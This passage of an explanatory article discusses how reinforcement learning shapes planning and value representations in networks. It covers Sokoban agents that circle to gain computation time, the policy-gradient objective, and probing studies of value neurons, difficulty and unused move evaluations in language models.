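Both groups gave their networks extra computation before the first move by showing them the first position repeatedly without carrying out any action. Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, which allowed 15 extra passes through the layers. Over those passes, the routes that their probes read out predicted the network's later actions steadily more accurately. They also tested the network every million steps during early training. It began to solve more levels when given extra time at about the same point that the probes began to find good routes.

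In Taufeeque and colleagues' tests, six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. The gain came mainly from levels with long solutions. The network solved some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the network pushed the first box in those levels onto a target about four steps too early, which often blocked the other boxes.

The network had also learned to gain extra time for computation. Near the start of a level, it sometimes walked in a small circle without touching any box, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1. When these circles began, the probe's predictions were worse than at comparable moments (an F1 score of 51% versus 68%), and they improved faster during the circling. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving,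 these networks replaced much of the circling with standing still.

The reward explains why training would produce this circling. Six wasted steps reduce the reward by 0.6, and completing a level adds 10, so the delay makes up for the lost reward if it raises the chance of success by six percentage points, even ignoring the other penalties for failure. Circling is useful only through its effect on later decisions. A network trained to copy recorded games would learn to circle only if the recorded players did.

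### How a reward changes earlier tokens

Developers use the same principle to train language models. The model writes a whole answer, a program or another model scores it, and the score changes the probabilities of the tokens that the model chose. Let x be the question, y₁ to y_T the tokens of the answer and R its reward. The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\Big[(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big].$$

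This is the policy gradient. The number b is a baseline. A popular method called GRPO, for example, uses the average reward of several answers to the same question. If an answer scores above the baseline, training raises the probability of every token in it, including the first, even though the reward came only at the end. Some of those tokens made no difference, but the updates to their probabilities tend to cancel out over many answers.

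For next-token prediction, the corresponding direction of change is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where the tokens w come from a document. The sums look alike, but here every token has the same weight, and the model didn't choose the text. The factor R − b supplies what teacher forcing leaves out, a reward for influencing later text as well as preparing for it.

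Suppose a model starts a solution with method A half the time and method B the other half. Method A leads to a correct answer in 80% of cases and method B in 40%, so the average reward is 0.6. If reinforcement learning weights each token by the reward minus this average, the first token of A has an average weight of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and the first token of B has 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which shifts the model towards A. If the model instead learns from documents that use each method equally often, its next-token loss on that first token is already as low as it can be, and whether the solutions are correct has no effect on the choice.

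But the model could shift towards A without representing its chance of success, simply by learning a habit of starting with A. A reward for the final answer also doesn't remove the difficulty of the star graph, though it does favour a model that writes out the path backwards before answering. Training could thus move planning out of the hidden states and into the text, where the written steps serve much the same purpose as walking in circles does in Sokoban.

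### Predicted success inside language models

For a reward of 1 or 0 at the end, the value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will complete it correctly. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for this quantity in hidden states. They give a theoretical reason to expect it, from an idealised form of reinforcement learning in which the best policy satisfies

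$$\log \pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\tau}.$$

Here Q* is the value of taking action a in state s, V* is the overall value of the state, and τ is a constant that sets how random the policy is. Adding the same amount to the value of every action raises V* by that amount and leaves the policy unchanged. A perfect policy therefore needs to reflect which actions are better than others, but not how likely the model is to succeed overall, so the equation gives less reason to expect a representation of success than it first appears to.

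Xu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the value from a hidden state, and found that it predicted success about as well when they kept fewer than 1% of the numbers in that state. Across four models and two sets of questions, these "value neurons" gave an average AUROC of 0.67 (guessing scores 0.5) before the model had written anything. A linear probe on the whole hidden state scored 0.60, and question length alone scored 0.62. For the smallest model, question length predicted success better than the value neurons on both sets.

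In a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, removing these neurons by setting 1% of the numbers in one early layer to zero reduced accuracy from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing randomly chosen numbers had almost no effect. Removing the neurons affected performance on factual questions much less than on reasoning problems. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen numbers may be unusually large, and removing such numbers can break a model regardless of what they represent. Reasoning problems may also have been more affected because they require long answers, in which small errors have more chances to accumulate.

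The same value neurons tended to appear in two models that different groups had trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model, as would be expected if the base model already had them. Other kinds of model, including ordinary instruction-tuned ones, also contained value neurons, so training on correct answers to mathematics problems doesn't seem to be necessary to produce them. To find out what reinforcement learning added, researchers would need to measure the base model in the same way.

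Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, probed the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B during reinforcement learning with GRPO. A linear probe for how difficult humans find a problem became more accurate as the model's test scores rose. A probe for difficulty estimated from language models' performance became less accurate.

The second measure may be closer to the model's own chance of success, but its labels came from earlier performance, and a problem the model has since learned to solve is no longer as hard for the model as its label suggests. The measure's decline is therefore not clear evidence against a growing internal forecast. A better test would recalculate the model's success rate at each stage of training. The first result is also ambiguous, because a problem's difficulty is a property of the text already read, and a model can recognise it without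 predicting anything about its own answer.

How much a model gains from reinforcement learning may depend on what it represents beforehand. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) compared models with different amounts of pretraining on Rubik's cubes, using 41 models for each cube size. Apart from the weakest models, those whose hidden states let a probe read the cube's state more accurately improved more with GRPO. Many of the weakest models on the small cube solved almost nothing, so they had hardly any reward to learn from. On the larger cube, however, the probe's accuracy correlated almost perfectly with the models' success both before and after reinforcement learning, so it may only indicate how good a model already is. The probe also measured the cube's present state, not a plan for solving it.

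Another question is whether a reasoning model's hidden states contain the answer before its written reasoning reaches it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that, for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained largely by reinforcement learning, a probe that could combine many positions predicted the final answer to multiple-choice questions with 88% accuracy. A linear probe reached only 32%, slightly better than chance. An identical probe trained on random labels served as a control. This control doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe predicted R1's answer from the question, as a capable reader could, because R1 often answers correctly. The results also come from a model that had already been trained, so they don't show what reinforcement learning contributed.

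No one appears to have used patching experiments like those on Leela to compare the same language model before and after reinforcement learning. The nearest comparison is between base and instruction-tuned models writing couplets, but instruction tuning usually combines several kinds of training, so any difference may not be due to reinforcement learning.

### Good forecasts and bad choices

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes something in language models that resembles Leela's forgotten puzzles. Three models, including GPT-OSS-20B, navigated small grids while seeing only the neighbouring squares. A linear probe on the hidden state just before each move estimated how far from the goal each direction would leave the model. The models often walked back and forth even when what they had already seen favoured another direction.

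In 34% to 58% of the situations, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first and the model chose a worse one. The opposite happened in less than 2%. In a simulated online shop, where the researchers used 40 continuations by the same model to estimate the value of clicking on a product, the probe was right and the model was wrong in about 40% of cases.

The causal evidence is weaker for these language models than for Leela. Patching showed that Leela's output depended on the look-ahead even when the network played another move, whereas steering the language models along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects. The models may have worked out the best move but failed to use it. Alternatively, the probe may have partly computed the distances itself, since the map was easy to read from the models' hidden states. Luo and colleagues did find that the probe ranked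 moves correctly when the direct route was blocked, so it wasn't just measuring straight-line distance.

They had more success with a different steering method, based on how hidden states naturally change when one option becomes better than another. They used the probe to decide when and where to steer, and raised the average reward of Qwen2.5-32B in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452. This suggests the information is useful, but it doesn't show that the unmodified model normally computes a value and then ignores it.
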